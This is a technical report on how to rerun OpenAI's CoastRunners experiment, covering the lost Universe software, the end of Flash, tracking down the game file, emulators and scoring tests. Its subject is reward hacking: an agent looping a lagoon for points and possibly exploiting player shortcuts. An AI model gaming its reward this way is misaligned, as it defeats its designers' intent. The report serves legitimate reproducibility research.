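The client library is better preserved than the remote because its source code is public. Several people kept copies of the repository, and PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, has listed both "universe" and "go_vncdriver", the component that handled the remote desktop, among OpenAI's projects. One copy of the repository may be especially useful. Its documentation lacks the changelog that begins on 27 December 2016, which suggests that someone copied it before then. On that date, six days after the boat-race post, OpenAI changed how the library recorded an agent's episodes in a way that broke older code, so the earlier copy is probably closer to what OpenAI used for the boat.

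The library is also hard to run. OpenAI supported Python 2.7 and 3.5 and used 3.5 for its own work, but Python support for both versions ended in 2020. The library also depends on Gym, which was "wholly unmaintained" by late 2020, according to the Farama Foundation. By the time OpenAI handed Gym over in early 2021, even installing it often failed. The new maintainers then changed it a great deal, including its core interface.

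Users of Gym Retro have already had trouble with newer versions of Gym. The blog post *openai retro cheat sheet* (2024) describes a short example that failed because the installed version of Gym lacked a function that Retro needed. Installing an older version, 0.25.2, fixed that error, but a second one required version 0.21.0. The installer could not find it, so the blogger downloaded it directly from OpenAI's repository. Universe is sixteen months older than Retro and probably needs an even earlier version of Gym.

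Universe marks the end of an episode with a single flag. Gymnasium, the current successor to Gym, uses two flags to distinguish episodes that end within the game from those cut off by an outside time limit. A few lines of code can translate between the two systems, but whoever writes them for CoastRunners has to decide which kind of ending applies, because OpenAI's post does not specify it.

The desktop component looks like the most awkward part, since OpenAI wrote it in another language, Go, and compiled it for use from Python. It did so for speed. The design goal was for one program to handle 20 games at 60 frames a second, and at three bytes per pixel that comes to

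$$20 \times 60 \times 1024 \times 768 \times 3 \approx 2.8 \text{ billion bytes a second.}$$

A rerun with one game at the starter agent's 5 frames a second needs about 12 million bytes a second, less than half a percent of that. Even 16 copies of the game would need about 190 million. An ordinary VNC program could probably handle that rate, so a researcher who can't compile the Go component has little reason to keep trying.

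Replacing the whole client is also possible, but existing replacements are dated too. *FlashRL* dropped the browser and ran games in a standalone Flash emulator on a virtual screen, using VNC to view and control them. It was still limited to the game's normal speed, usually 30 frames a second, and its test agent trained for two days on a game called Multitask 2 without learning to control the second of the game's four phases for long. The code was last updated in August 2021, and its to-do list still includes a fault that stops the VNC component from starting a server for the game. μniverse avoided more of Universe's problems. It controlled the clock that its HTML5 games used, so games could run faster than real time on a fast machine and did not fall behind on a slow one. It also needed no neural network to read the score. μniverse cannot run Flash, but a new system for CoastRunners would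 benefit from copying both features.

### Repairable, replaceable and irrecoverable losses

In the table below, "repairable" means someone could get the original working again, and "replaceable" means other software or a new arrangement could do the same job. "Irrecoverable" means the information is missing from public sources, although OpenAI may still have it.

| Loss | Type | What a rerun can do |
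|---|---|---|
| Client library | Repairable | Run an early copy with Python 3.5 and a Gym version from the same period |
| Go desktop component | Replaceable | Use an ordinary VNC program |
| Flash-games image | Repairable if a copy survives, otherwise replaceable | Build a new container around the game file |
| Score reader | Replaceable | Take the score from the game's code or train a new reader |
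| The original reader's errors | Irrecoverable without the image and the game | Report results without trying to imitate them |
| Menu clicks and choice of track | Irrecoverable without the image and the game | Search every track for the lagoon |
| Permission to distribute the game | Replaceable | Ask the owner, or publish a hash and let others find the file |
| Internal benchmark and its human scores | Irrecoverable | Record new human players |

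Losing the human scores limits a rerun more than any other loss. OpenAI could record people playing any Universe game by saving the traffic between their VNC viewer and the remote. At launch it was compiling a large set of these recordings and planned to make them public, but after the deprecation the documentation still listed them as a future release. If OpenAI recorded the boat-race players this way, the files would show which track they raced on, how long they played and whether any of them went into the lagoon. New players could provide a fresh baseline, but their scores would not show what the original 20 percent was measured against.

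## What was lost when Flash was withdrawn

If the boat race, CoastRunners, was a Flash game, it no longer runs in an ordinary browser, because the major browsers have dropped Flash Player. But OpenAI packaged its own browser with the games in Universe, and a Flash player from 2016 is too old to contain the date check that Adobe later used to block Flash content. If a copy of the Universe container image survives with a player inside, that player should still work on a machine that stays offline.

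### From the announcement to the block

In July 2017, seven months after OpenAI's boat-race post, Adobe announced in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* that it would stop updating and distributing Flash Player at the end of 2020. Adobe argued that open standards such as HTML5 now offered most of what plug-ins had pioneered. The same day, Chromium Blog's *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (2017) reported that the share of Chrome's daily desktop users who visited a site with Flash had fallen from over 80 percent to 17 percent in three years.

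The table below combines dates from Adobe with dates from the *Flash Roadmap* of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The dates for Chrome 88 and Firefox 85 come from gHacks' *Google Chrome 88 is a security update* (2021) and PC Gamer's *Google Chrome finally kills off Adobe Flash* (2021).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Chrome 54 stops including Flash Player in the browser's own package |
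| 25 July 2017 | Adobe announces the end of Flash |
| September 2018 | Chrome 69 starts asking for permission to run Flash again after every restart |
| July 2019 | Chrome 76 turns Flash off by default |
| September 2020 | Safari 14 drops Flash |
| October 2020 | Adobe starts prompting users to uninstall the player |
| 31 December 2020 | Adobe ends support |
| 12 January 2021 | Adobe's block on Flash content takes effect |
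| January 2021 | Google marks Flash Player as out of date in all versions of Chrome, which blocks it |
| 19 January 2021 | Chrome 88 removes Flash completely |
| 26 January 2021 | Scheduled release of Firefox 85, the first Firefox without Flash |
| September 2021 | Google's target for ending the override that let companies keep Flash in older versions of Chrome |

Adobe's block on Flash content stopped people from playing games. The end of support alone would not have done so, since software usually keeps running without updates. Adobe originally planned to block content as soon as support ended, but a later notice allowed twelve more days, according to Data Horde's *Adobe’s “End of Life” Killswitch for Flash Player* (2020), a post on a site about digital archiving.

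### The date check

Adobe built the block into Flash Player. Versions that include it check the date on the computer's clock and, from 12 January 2021, do not play Flash content unless an administrator has made an exception. A community manager on Adobe's support forum wrote in *End Of Life Adobe Flash Player exact 12th Jan end date/time* (2021) that the block would start just after midnight, local time.

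Users could see the effect in advance by changing their clocks. In November 2020, *Flash player stops working after 12 JAN 2021!* (Tim, 2020) reported that the latest player worked with the date set to 11 January but not 13 January. According to Data Horde's *A Preview of the Flash Kill Switch*, a blocked user sees, in place of the game, a button that opens Adobe's end-of-life page. A game that had loaded before midnight would keep running until the user reloaded the page.

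Setting the clock back should therefore get even a late version working again. A Docker container uses its host's clock, so this would be simpler in a virtual machine.

Adobe's staff would not tell users which version introduced the check. In *Flash Versions with Time Bomb* (2020), someone responsible for factory equipment that depended on Flash asked for the version number several times, and an Adobe employee replied with a link to the company's enterprise page and a warning against older versions. The available evidence comes mostly from users:

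- One user in *Flash Player will be blocked after 2021* (2020) recommended version 32.0.0.363 or lower, and another found that 32.0.0.344 ran perfectly with the date set to February 2021.
- A user who replied to Tim named 32.0.0.371 as the last version before the check.
- Data Horde dates the check to versions from mid-2020. The June 2020 release was 32.0.0.387, according to a user in *How to white list URL* (2020).

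These reports agree if the check arrived with 32.0.0.387. How Adobe's exceptions work also points to that release. According to Adobe's administration guide (2020), the June 2020 release added an "allow list" that let companies restrict Flash Player to web addresses they trusted. The list was optional at first, but after the end of support, the player turns it on automatically and ignores any setting that would turn it off. The block thus looks like an allow list that starts empty, and Adobe would have had little reason to ship the two separately.

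To make an exception, an administrator adds lines to *mms.cfg*, a text file that the player reads when it starts. Each line can permit one file, a folder or a whole site, but no line can permit everything, as Tim found when he tried. He then listed Adobe's own site, which also failed. An Adobe employee suspected that he had put the file in the wrong place, since Chrome keeps a separate copy for each user profile. Another user in the thread got Flash working on the day of the block with a list of permitted sites and Firefox 78.6.1, from Mozilla's extended-support series. *Adobe Flash Player alternatives*, from the software company BMC, also confirms that Flash continued to run this way.

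So even a late version of Flash Player could run the boat race if *mms.cfg* had one line allowing the local copy of the game. The setting names can cause trouble in the June 2020 release, however. In *Why is WhitelistUrlPattern not documented in Adobe Flash admin guide*, the same community manager explained that the names first used "Whitelist" and that Adobe changed this to "AllowList" in the next update. This probably explains why the list had no effect for the user with 32.0.0.387, who had used the newer names.

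### Whether a player from 2016 still runs

OpenAI's description of the image mentions only "a headless Chrome with Flash enabled" and does not give versions. But OpenAI abandoned Universe in April 2018, more than two years before the June 2020 release, so any player saved in the image almost certainly predates the date check.

The user's test of version 32.0.0.344 supports the view that players without the check keep working. The practice of Flashpoint, a project that preserves Flash games, also supports it. Data Horde reports that the Flashpoint team uses the oldest player that can run the whole collection, to reduce the risk of including the check.

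There is more reason to doubt that the image contains a player at all. Until Chrome 54, a copy of Chrome came with Flash Player inside. Google then moved the player to Chrome's component updater, which downloads it separately. As this happened less than two months before Universe launched, OpenAI could have built the image in any of these ways:

1. With Chrome 53 or earlier, in which case the player is probably in the browser's own folder.
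2. With a newer Chrome and a separate copy of the player. This was easy on Linux, as *Pepper Flash installer* noted in October 2016 that Adobe offered the plug-in as a download and that Ubuntu users could install it as a package.
3. With a newer Chrome that downloaded the player when the container started. In that case the image has no player, and the download would presumably fail today.

The third option seems unlikely, because every new container would have had to wait for the download before its first race. Anyone with the image can check by unpacking it and searching for *libpepflashplayer.so*, the Linux file for Chrome's version of the plug-in. If the file is missing, they could add a Flash player from the same period.

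Google's own block is a separate obstacle. Google's *Flash Player is no longer available* states that Flash content will not play "in any version of Chrome", which would include the one in the image. But Google could not rewrite copies of Chrome that people had already installed. Chromium links the final stage of the block to a change in "Plugin Meta Data", which suggests that Chrome downloads a list of outdated plug-ins and blocks whatever is on it. A browser that never goes online would not receive the new list, so it would be sensible to disconnect the image from the network before first starting it. Even a short connection might be enough to update the list.

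Anyone building a new container would also do better with a version of Chrome before 69. If Universe restarted the browser when resetting it between episodes, later versions would require permission to run Flash before every race, and a script would have to handle the prompt. The standalone projector avoids this.

### What the end of Flash on the web changed

The loss of browser support matters most to people who want to play Flash games on a web page. It would also prevent a researcher from running the old game in a new version of Chrome, but it does not affect a container with its own browser.

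Websites also had little reason to keep offering games that their visitors could no longer play. This wouldn't have affected the original setup, because Universe loaded each game from a page inside the container. It could be a serious problem for anyone without the image. They need to find the game file elsewhere, because an old Flash player can't run the game without it.

A version of Coast Runners that is playable in a current browser cannot be using Adobe's plug-in. It may be the original file running in an emulator, or it may be an HTML5 rewrite, since Adobe had encouraged developers to move their Flash content to open formats. A rewrite could look identical but differ in how many points a target is worth or how soon it reappears. Those details decide whether the lagoon loop outscores a normal race, so testing a rewrite would not count as a rerun. A researcher should therefore check that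 the page loads a SWF file before drawing conclusions from the score.

### The risk of an unpatched player

Adobe's warnings against old players are reasonable for people browsing the web. A flaw in Flash Player can allow a malicious SWF file to run its own code on the computer, and Kaspersky's *Gone in a Flash* (2021) points out that any flaws discovered after Adobe ended support will remain unfixed. A player from 2016 is riskier because it also lacks four years of fixes that Adobe released, and attackers may already know how to exploit the flaws those fixes addressed.

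Attacks on a browser plug-in usually come through a web page. A rerun needs to open only one game, on a machine with no outside connection, which removes most of the danger. The agent can run on the same machine or reach it over a private network. A virtual machine is again a better choice than a container alone. The person with the factory equipment made a similar argument in reply to Adobe, saying that other measures could reduce the security risks of older versions.

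Isolation does not help if the player or the game file is already infected. Adobe's end-of-life notice, quoted by Data Horde, describes unauthorised downloads of Flash Player as a common source of malware. A copy from an old laboratory machine is safer than one from an unfamiliar website, and a matching hash from an independent copy would help confirm that nobody has altered it. Researchers can restore the virtual machine to a clean state after each session and copy out only the scores and screen recordings.

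### Who may distribute the player

Adobe restricted redistribution of Flash Player long before withdrawing it. The *Flash Player Admin Guide* for version 25, which dates from Universe's lifetime, required anyone deploying the player to get a free distribution licence first. The version 32 guide has the same rule, and applicants had to use a company or organisation's email address. An Adobe employee confirmed on the forum that embedding the player in any application requires a licence.

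Adobe has since removed its download pages. It refers companies that still need Flash to HARMAN, its official distributor for enterprise customers. According to Adobe, HARMAN's services may include updated players for internal use and custom applications that load specified Flash content. One forum user reported in July 2020 that HARMAN was asking $25,000 a year for each platform, or $5,000 for a 30-day trial. If those prices are right, a licensed player would be expensive for testing a single boat race. It would also differ more from the 2016 setup than an old copy of Flash Player would. Adobe's *Update on Flash Player EOL* also names Zhongcheng as a distributor, but only for mainland China.

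Running an old copy of Flash Player privately is probably less of a problem than passing it on. Adobe strongly discourages people from using the player, but it also documents how to override the block "at the user's own risk", so it seems to accept that some people will use it. The terms can be checked in the licence that came with the particular version.

Anyone who publishes a container image with Flash Player inside also distributes the player. Any licence OpenAI had for this might not cover other people. A laboratory that wants others to repeat its test could leave out the restricted files, as OpenAI did with Retro, and publish only the script that builds the container, along with the player's version number and hash.

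## Finding the game file and running it today

### Who made CoastRunners

A rerun needs the CoastRunners file. The best clue to its origin is the link on the game's name in OpenAI's boat-race post, which presumably leads to the page OpenAI regarded as the game's home. If that page is on Kongregate, it should also identify the developer, because developers uploaded their own games there. If the page has disappeared, anyone can look up its address in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages.

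Without that page, the best guess at the developer is LongAnimals, which made Coaster Racer, one of the racing games in the public Universe release. LaunchBox Games Database lists Coaster Racer as a browser game that Kongregate published in October 2010. Jay Is Games' review of Coaster Racer describes a fast race past other cars with jumps over gaps in the track, and the Coast Runners on Jori Games also has rival racers and jumps. The similar titles and gameplay make a common developer plausible but don't prove it. If the guess is right, CoastRunners probably dates from around 2010 or a few years later, though all we know for certain is that it existed by December 2016.

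According to LaunchBox Games Database, Coaster Racer has eight tracks, and players must finish high enough on one to unlock the next. If CoastRunners works the same way, the menu clicks in OpenAI's container could have reached only the tracks open to a new player, most likely just the first, since the container presumably started without saved progress. The first track would be the place to start looking for the lagoon. Unlocking tracks would also give human players a reason to finish that was not part of the score, and so not part of the agent's reward.

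### Where a copy might be

Flashpoint is the obvious collection to search. Flashpoint Archive's *Searching the Collection* recommends the online search tool because the downloadable lists have been out of date since version 11.1. Searching for both "CoastRunners", OpenAI's spelling, and "Coast Runners" may help, because Flashpoint Archive's *Extended FAQ* lists punctuation as a common reason for failed searches. It is not yet clear whether Flashpoint holds the game. An empty result would not mean that the game is lost, because Flashpoint removes games when their owners ask, as it did with everything by the developer Nitrome.

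The Wayback Machine is less likely to have a playable copy. Flashpoint Archive warns that the Wayback Machine is poor at saving games made of several files, and that games locked to their original website won't run there. A saved page would still be useful without a working game, because its source code would normally contain the SWF file's address and any settings the page passed to the game.

The game file may also be on an old computer whose owner played CoastRunners years ago and doesn't know it is still there. In 2020 Data Horde publicised a Flashpoint tool that recovers games from browser caches, the folders where browsers keep copies of downloaded files.

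The game on Jori Games is the easiest lead to check. The site lists no developer, release date or file format, but finding the format takes less than a minute. According to TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted speedruns (playthroughs built one frame at a time), right-clicking a game running in Ruffle brings up a "Copy Debug Info" option, and the copied information includes the address of the SWF file. If the option is missing, the game is probably an HTML5 port and no use for a rerun. Flash games can't be converted to HTML5 automatically, according to Flashpoint Archive, so a developer would have had to rebuild it.

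### Checking that it is the right file

If the Universe container image survives with CoastRunners inside, a matching hash would show that a newly found file is identical to OpenAI's copy. TASVideos asks speedrunners for an MD5 hash, which is enough to catch accidental differences. SHA-256 is better for a file from an unknown source, because attackers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

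A mismatch would be harder to interpret, since websites often made small changes to the games they hosted. A researcher could use the free program JPEXS to turn both SWF files back into readable code and compare how they place targets, make them reappear and award points. If those parts match, a different logo or a missing advertisement shouldn't affect the result.

Without the container image, OpenAI's video of the agent is the best reference for checking a candidate game file. DeepMind's (2020) caption for a clip of the boat race describes a boat speeding around a marina and collecting green blocks. The file should have the same scenery and score display as the video, and one of its tracks should have a lagoon with three targets that reappear. If no track has such a lagoon, the file is the wrong game or an altered version.

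Appearance alone won't distinguish the original from a careful port, but the video can also supply numbers. If the score is legible, the change at each hit gives the value of a target. If the targets are in view when they return, counting frames gives the time they take to reappear. With a video at $f$ frames a second, each end of the interval is uncertain by up to one frame. Averaging over $N$ consecutive returns gives an error of at most about

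$$\frac{2}{fN}\ \text{seconds}.$$

At 30 frames a second, timing ten returns in a row would give the interval to within about 0.007 seconds. This assumes OpenAI didn't speed up or cut the recording. An in-game clock, if one is visible, would reveal either change. A port could match the original in both points and timing, but one that differs in either would be easy to rule out.

The size of the game window is a weaker check. JPEXS shows the width and height stored in the SWF file, which should match those in Universe's registry if CoastRunners has an entry there.

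### Why the right file might not run

Some Flash games contain a site lock, code that stops the game from running anywhere except on approved websites. Others load graphics, sounds or levels from separate files, so the main SWF file starts and then stalls. Flashpoint Archive's *Flash Curation* describes several further problems:

- A game may need "flashvars", settings that its web page passes to it. One Newgrounds game will not start without the site's own variables, even when Flashpoint imitates the original web address.
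- A game may check for a browser or call the page's JavaScript, neither of which works in a standalone player.
- The advertising and publishing network Mochi Media let developers encrypt their games. The network has closed, and some of these games now show only a blank screen. JPEXS can often extract the decrypted game from the player's memory, although the result has a different hash from the original.

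OpenAI ran its Flash games from a page inside the container, so its copy of CoastRunners either had no site lock or had one that allowed this. Anyone who finds that copy is therefore less likely to be stopped by a site lock, but a copy from a public portal could still be locked.

A game that depends on a server can lose part of its content and still appear to work. Deeper Beige's *Speed Racer Chaser* is a developer's account of one such game, a Flash racing game. The developer disliked computer-controlled drivers, so the game recorded real players and stored their races on a server. At the start of each race, the server sent up to eight of these recordings as opponents, a download of about one megabyte. As the game became popular, the downloads used too much bandwidth, and the developer cut the number of opponents to four, then two, then none. The copy on the developer's own site can still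 have all eight.

So two people who played Speed Racer Chaser in different months could have faced a full field of rivals or none at all. A preserved copy without the server might also have no rivals, and an agent trained on it would learn to drive on an empty track. In CoastRunners, the lagoon loop would be easier without rivals, since OpenAI's boat repeatedly crashed into other boats.

Those crashes also suggest that CoastRunners doesn't work like Speed Racer Chaser. A recorded car can't react to being hit, so Deeper Beige let the cars pass through one another. The boats in CoastRunners collide, so they probably aren't simple recordings. The game could still use a server for something else, such as Kongregate's high scores. Running it offline while logging every failed request would show what it tries to load.

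### The projector, Flashpoint and Ruffle

Anyone with a complete copy of the game has three practical ways to run it. The simplest is Adobe's standalone projector, which speedrunners still use. In *Playing and Speedrunning Using Standalone Flash Player 32*, Rubiksmath recommends a download that contains the projector and the Kongregate version of a game. The projector contains Adobe's own code, so it should reproduce physics and scoring faithfully, but it doesn't bypass site locks or supply missing files.

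Flashpoint solves those problems by running games through a server on the user's own computer that imitates the original website. The game usually still runs in Adobe's player, and a contributor to a TASVideos forum thread by greysondn, Bobthefloater and PASRC describes Flashpoint as largely a front end for the standard Flash Player. Flashpoint's Infinity edition downloads games one at a time and can then run them offline, while the Ultimate edition needs more than a terabyte of disk space. But Flashpoint cannot replace every lost server. Flashpoint Archive's *Broken Games* includes one game that never gets past its title screen because it needs a server.

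Flashpoint also includes several versions of Flash Player, because a newer version can change how a game behaves. In the latest player, the car in Shopping Mall Parking constantly takes damage and won't move. Choosing a player from the same period as the SWF version in the file's header fixes this. A boat that caught fire too easily might have a similar problem, so anyone rerunning the experiment should try a player from 2016 before drawing conclusions from a strange result.

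Ruffle replaces Adobe's player. It is safer and much easier to control, but it has to reimplement every part of Flash that a game relies on. Flash's programming language, ActionScript, needs one engine for versions 1 and 2 and another for version 3. Early testers in greysondn and colleagues' thread found Ruffle fairly good at games written in versions 1 and 2 but saw no support for version 3. TASVideos gives a setting that suppresses Ruffle's warning about unsupported version 3 content in builds up to July 2023, so Ruffle could run some version 3 games by then. TASVideos has updated its instructions for builds from February 2025 onwards and still calls Ruffle a work in progress that can't run every game.

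One missing function can break a game, so an overall compatibility figure for either generation of ActionScript would not show whether the boat race works. The generation CoastRunners needs is also unknown. A SWF version below 9 would mean ActionScript 1 or 2. From version 9 onwards, a file can use either generation, and JPEXS would show which. A racing game from around 2010 could use either one. Speed Racer Chaser, for instance, used ActionScript 2.

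| | Adobe's projector | Flashpoint | Ruffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the game | Adobe's | Usually Adobe's | Independent |
| Site locks | No help | Imitates the original site | Can supply a false web address |
| Games with several files | Often fail | Runs them if the archive is complete | Needs the files in the right place |
| Control over time | Real time | Real time | Frame by frame with libTAS |
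| Best use in a rerun | Reference scores | Finding and loading the game | Searching for routes and repeating tests |

### Frame-by-frame play with libTAS

libTAS is a Linux program that speedrunners use to control another program's clock and input. It can pause a game, advance it by one frame, save its complete state and return to that state later. The result is a "movie", a file listing which keys are down in each frame, and anyone with the same software can play the movie back to reproduce the run.

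Making this work for Flash took several years. In greysondn and colleagues' thread, one user got the older emulator Gnash running under libTAS, but the game locked up whenever it played a sound. Early builds of Ruffle ran only with a graphics system that libTAS didn't support. libTAS 1.4.3 fixed the main problems, and users then completed full runs in which the recorded inputs stayed in sync with the game.

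The most useful feature for an experimenter is that, unlike the games in Universe, this one waits while the agent chooses an action. The agent could take a second to decide without losing any game time. An experimenter could also save the game at the entrance to the lagoon and try hundreds of circles from the same position, without driving there each time.

Frame-by-frame play would also help test OpenAI's claim that the agent scored more than anyone could by finishing normally. A speedrunner could build a near-perfect normal race that collects as many targets as possible. If that run outscored the loop over the same length of play, the claim would be false. Otherwise, the claim would be much more credible but still unproven, because a better route might exist.

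The correct frame rate for libTAS is stored in the SWF file. TASVideos warns that too low a rate makes the game run too fast, while too high a rate freezes Ruffle. Runs should also start without saved data so that other people can reproduce them. If CoastRunners locks its later tracks, a run on one of them must include the races that unlock it.

*dekutony's Flash Bunny Money in 01:09.31* (dekutony, 2025), a run of a promotional platform game, shows what to record. It lists the versions of libTAS, Ruffle and Linux, the graphics setting, and the SWF file's hash, and it names Flashpoint as the source of the game. dekutony labels only one of the submission's two different MD5 hashes as the SWF file's, so it helps to label each hash with its file.

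dekutony also mentions a shortcut that bears directly on reward hacking. In Flash Player, pressing Ctrl and Enter together skips almost the whole game and starts the ending in about two seconds. dekutony could not get this to work in Ruffle. An agent with a full keyboard might discover such a shortcut and gain reward from a quirk of the player instead of the game. A rerun of the boat race should therefore limit the agent to the keys that steer the boat.

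### When two copies of a game differ

Small changes between copies of a Flash game can go unnoticed for years, as happened with The World's Hardest Game (2007). Some levels begin with a page of text and a "GO" button, which the player has to click in the original version. According to the notes with a speedrun on TASVideos, the website Coolmath Games changed its copy so that players could also press the space bar. Speedrunners adopted that version because holding the space bar was convenient. Years later, someone converted one of their runs to the original version and discovered that using the space bar added one frame at each of the six prompts, so every earlier frame-by-frame run had been six frames slower than necessary.

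Six frames are a fifth of a second in a run of about five minutes. A similar difference in the menus of CoastRunners would not meaningfully change the score, although it could spoil a recorded movie by shifting every later key press. The same difference in the targets' timing would affect the score more, because the loop would repeat it on every lap. If a lap takes 300 frames in one version and 301 in another, the boat scores about 0.3 percent less in the second, however long it runs.

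The same notes describe much larger differences between Ruffle and Flash Player. In Flash, some of the game's collision checks depend on the pixels Flash Player draws, so a fast-moving enemy can pass through the square without registering a hit. Ruffle doesn't reproduce this. The speedrunners' best run took 5:01.633 in Ruffle, about 2 percent longer than the 4:55.900 in Flash Player at the default window size.

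The differences on individual levels were much bigger than that total suggests. Level 8 took 10.467 seconds in Ruffle, while the best Flash run at any permitted window size took 8.4 seconds, about 20 percent less, because slipping through an enemy opened a different route. The lagoon loop is more like one level played over and over than a complete run, so an error there would not average out over a long session. A good overall match between Ruffle and Flash Player would therefore be weak evidence that Ruffle reproduces the lagoon accurately.

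Window size alone can change the result. In Flash Player, the best complete run ranged from 4:54.833 to 5:03.433 depending on window size, a wider gap than between Ruffle and Flash Player at the default size. A rerun should use the dimensions in the SWF file and keep them fixed. The starter agent's cropping relied on each game's registered size, which suggests OpenAI also ran games at their intended size.

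These results come from The World's Hardest Game, where tiny collision errors matter, and CoastRunners may be less sensitive to them. The coins in The World's Hardest Game use a simpler check based on rectangles around the objects, and the notes record no difference between the two players for coins. If the boat-race targets work the same way, Ruffle will probably handle them correctly. The lagoon walls and the other boats could still be a problem.

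### Comparing the emulator with the original player

Before relying on scores from Ruffle, a researcher should run the same inputs in Ruffle and Flash Player and compare the results. Delivering identical inputs to Flash Player is difficult because a script that presses keys in real time may be a frame early or late. People who play The World's Hardest Game solved this by modifying the game file to play back a list of inputs by itself, then running that file in both Flash Player and Ruffle. Another option is to run Flash Player under libTAS, which works for some games, according to greysondn and colleagues' thread.

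A modified file is no longer the original, so it should change nothing except the input and the recording of results. The same modification can print the boat's position, the state of each target and the score on every frame. Adobe's debug version of the player can save this output to a text file. A comparison could then go as follows:

1. Use one SWF file, clear its saved data, and fix the frame rate and window size.
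2. Prepare several short input lists: sitting still, driving into a wall, hitting a target and waiting for it to return, several laps of the lagoon, and a normal race.
3. Run each list several times in Flash Player, ideally in a version from 2016, to measure how much the game varies by itself.
4. Run the same lists in Ruffle and record the same values.
5. Compare the boat's position, the number of frames before each target returns, the points for each hit and the score at fixed times.

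The repeated runs in Flash Player matter because the other boats may move at random. Without them, a researcher could mistake the game's own randomness for an error in Ruffle. Let $(x_k, y_k)$ be the boat's position at frame $k$ in one player and $(x'_k, y'_k)$ its position in the other. The distance between them is

$$d_k = \sqrt{(x_k - x'_k)^2 + (y_k - y'_k)^2}.$$

If $d_k$ is no larger than the distance between two runs in Flash Player, there is no sign of an emulation error in the boat's movement. If $d_k$ suddenly grows at a collision, that suggests a problem in the collision code. Some later drift is acceptable, because an agent or a human player can correct for small differences that a recorded list of inputs can't.

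The earning rate of the loop is more important than its exact path. If a lap earns $v$ points and takes $L$ frames in Flash Player, and $v'$ points and $L'$ frames in Ruffle at the same frame rate, the loop's earning rates $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are related by

$$\frac{\rho'}{\rho} = \frac{v'}{v} \times \frac{L}{L'}.$$

If a lap of the loop earned the same points in both players but took 300 frames in Flash Player and 306 in Ruffle, the loop would earn about 2 percent less in Ruffle over the same number of frames. That would hardly matter if the loop beat a normal race by 20 percent, but it could change which scores higher if they were within 1 or 2 percent of each other. The normal race also needs to be timed in both players, since Ruffle might make it faster or slower too.

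Ruffle can fail in more obvious ways too. One user in greysondn and colleagues' thread reported that level 38 of a Club Penguin minigame was impossible to beat in the official builds, though a patched build fixed it. An agent trained on that level would have looked incompetent even though the emulator was at fault. If an agent can't finish the boat race in Ruffle, someone should first try to finish it by hand in both Ruffle and the projector. Ruffle and libTAS can help find routes worth testing, but the scores that decide whether the loop beats a normal race should come from Adobe's player.

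## Testing the loophole and retraining an agent

A researcher with a working copy of CoastRunners could check the scoring in an afternoon. Retraining agents would take days or weeks, so the scoring test should come first. If circling in the lagoon doesn't earn more points than racing, an agent trained on the score is unlikely to learn to circle, and the researcher most likely has the wrong version or track.

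### Driving the loop without a learning agent

A person or a script steers the boat to the lagoon, circles for several minutes and records the score as it rises. The same driver then finishes the race normally and records the final score.

Suppose each of the three targets is worth $v$ points and one circuit takes $t$ seconds. The loop then earns

$$\rho = \frac{3v}{t}$$

points a second. If a finishing run scores $S$ points in total, the loop overtakes it after

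$$\frac{S}{\rho} = \frac{St}{3v}$$

seconds. If the targets have different values, their sum replaces $3v$. The drive to the lagoon also counts. If it takes $a$ seconds and earns $p$ points on the way, the loop overtakes at $a + (S-p)t/(3v)$ seconds.

As an example with invented numbers, a boat that hits three 100-point targets on each 12-second circuit earns 25 points a second. If the best finishing run scores 3,000, the looping boat matches it after 120 seconds. If the boat first takes 15 seconds to reach the lagoon and picks up 400 points along the way, it matches that score after 119 seconds, so the approach makes almost no difference here.

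The game's code would give an upper limit on the loop's scoring rate before anyone drives it. A target that takes $P$ seconds to reappear can give points at most once every $P$ seconds, so the loop can never score more than $3v/P$ points a second, however well the boat turns. If that rate were too low to beat the score of a normal finish before the race ends, claim 1, that a loop can outscore a normal finish, would be false for that lagoon.

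The driving test is still necessary because the boat may not get close to the ceiling. A fair measurement lasts a full episode, includes every crash, and divides total points by total time, since a few clean laps would leave out the time lost to fires and collisions. The finishing run needs two versions, one that heads straight for the line and one that collects as many targets as possible on the way.

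Leaving the boat idle is also worth trying, because it might reveal a time limit. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test to sort 120 browser games into types. A script stopped all input for 60 seconds and checked whether the player lost, the game carried on or nothing happened. For the boat race, the idle test should continue until the race ends or the researcher decides to stop. If the game ends the race once the rivals have finished, that would limit how long the loop can run.

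A script gives more consistent laps than a person, and a simple one may be enough. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote short programs to play the games. Programs that couldn't see the screen while running won 78 of the 120 games, against 83 for programs that could, a difference small enough to be chance. However, the model could still look at the screen between programs. With a fixed list of key presses, a boat knocked off course by a rival would miss every later turn, so in real time it is safer to use a script that finds the boat on the screen and corrects its steering. Under libTAS, which controls the game frame by frame, a fixed list should work if the rivals behave identically on each run.

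### What the 20 percent figure implies about the clock

The table continues the invented example, with an invented human average of 2,600 points, to show how much the agent's lead depends on the unpublished episode length.

| Episode length | Loop score | Against the human average | Against the best finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 2,250 | 13% below | 25% below |
| 120 s | 3,000 | 15% above | Level |
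| 125 s | 3,125 | 20% above | 4% above |
| 240 s | 6,000 | 131% above | 100% above |

Depending on the episode length, the same driving in the same game can therefore fail to beat the normal race's score, beat it by 20 percent or beat it by far more. A rerun that reports one percentage without the episode length would repeat the original omission. It would be better to publish a full plot of score against time for both the loop and the normal race.

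The calculation also works backwards. If new players average $H$ points and the loop earns $\rho$ points a second, a 20 percent lead implies an episode of about

$$T = \frac{1.2H}{\rho}$$

seconds, or 125 seconds in the example. This is only an estimate of OpenAI's episode length, since the new players may be better or worse than the original ones and the original boat may have circled less efficiently. But if the estimate came out close to a time limit in the game, that would be decent evidence that OpenAI's episodes ended there.

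Whether looping outscores finishing can depend on what happens after a finish. Suppose the normal race in the example takes 100 seconds, a new race starts 5 seconds later, and points add up across races. A boat that finishes repeatedly earns $3000/105 \approx 28.6$ points a second, compared with 25 for the loop, so the loop never takes a permanent lead. If the episode allows only one race, the loop pulls ahead after two minutes. OpenAI's claim that circling beat completing the course fits the one-race case better, but a rerun should report both.

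### Rebuilding the training loop

Testing the claims about learning requires a connection between the game and an agent. The connection has to supply pictures, accept key presses, report rewards and restart the game.

The speed of the game will limit training long before screen capture does. *FlashRL* ran games on a virtual screen and could capture about 6,300 images a second on one desktop processor. Capturing 30 images a second used about 5 percent of the processor, and a boat-race agent making 5 decisions a second needs far fewer images.

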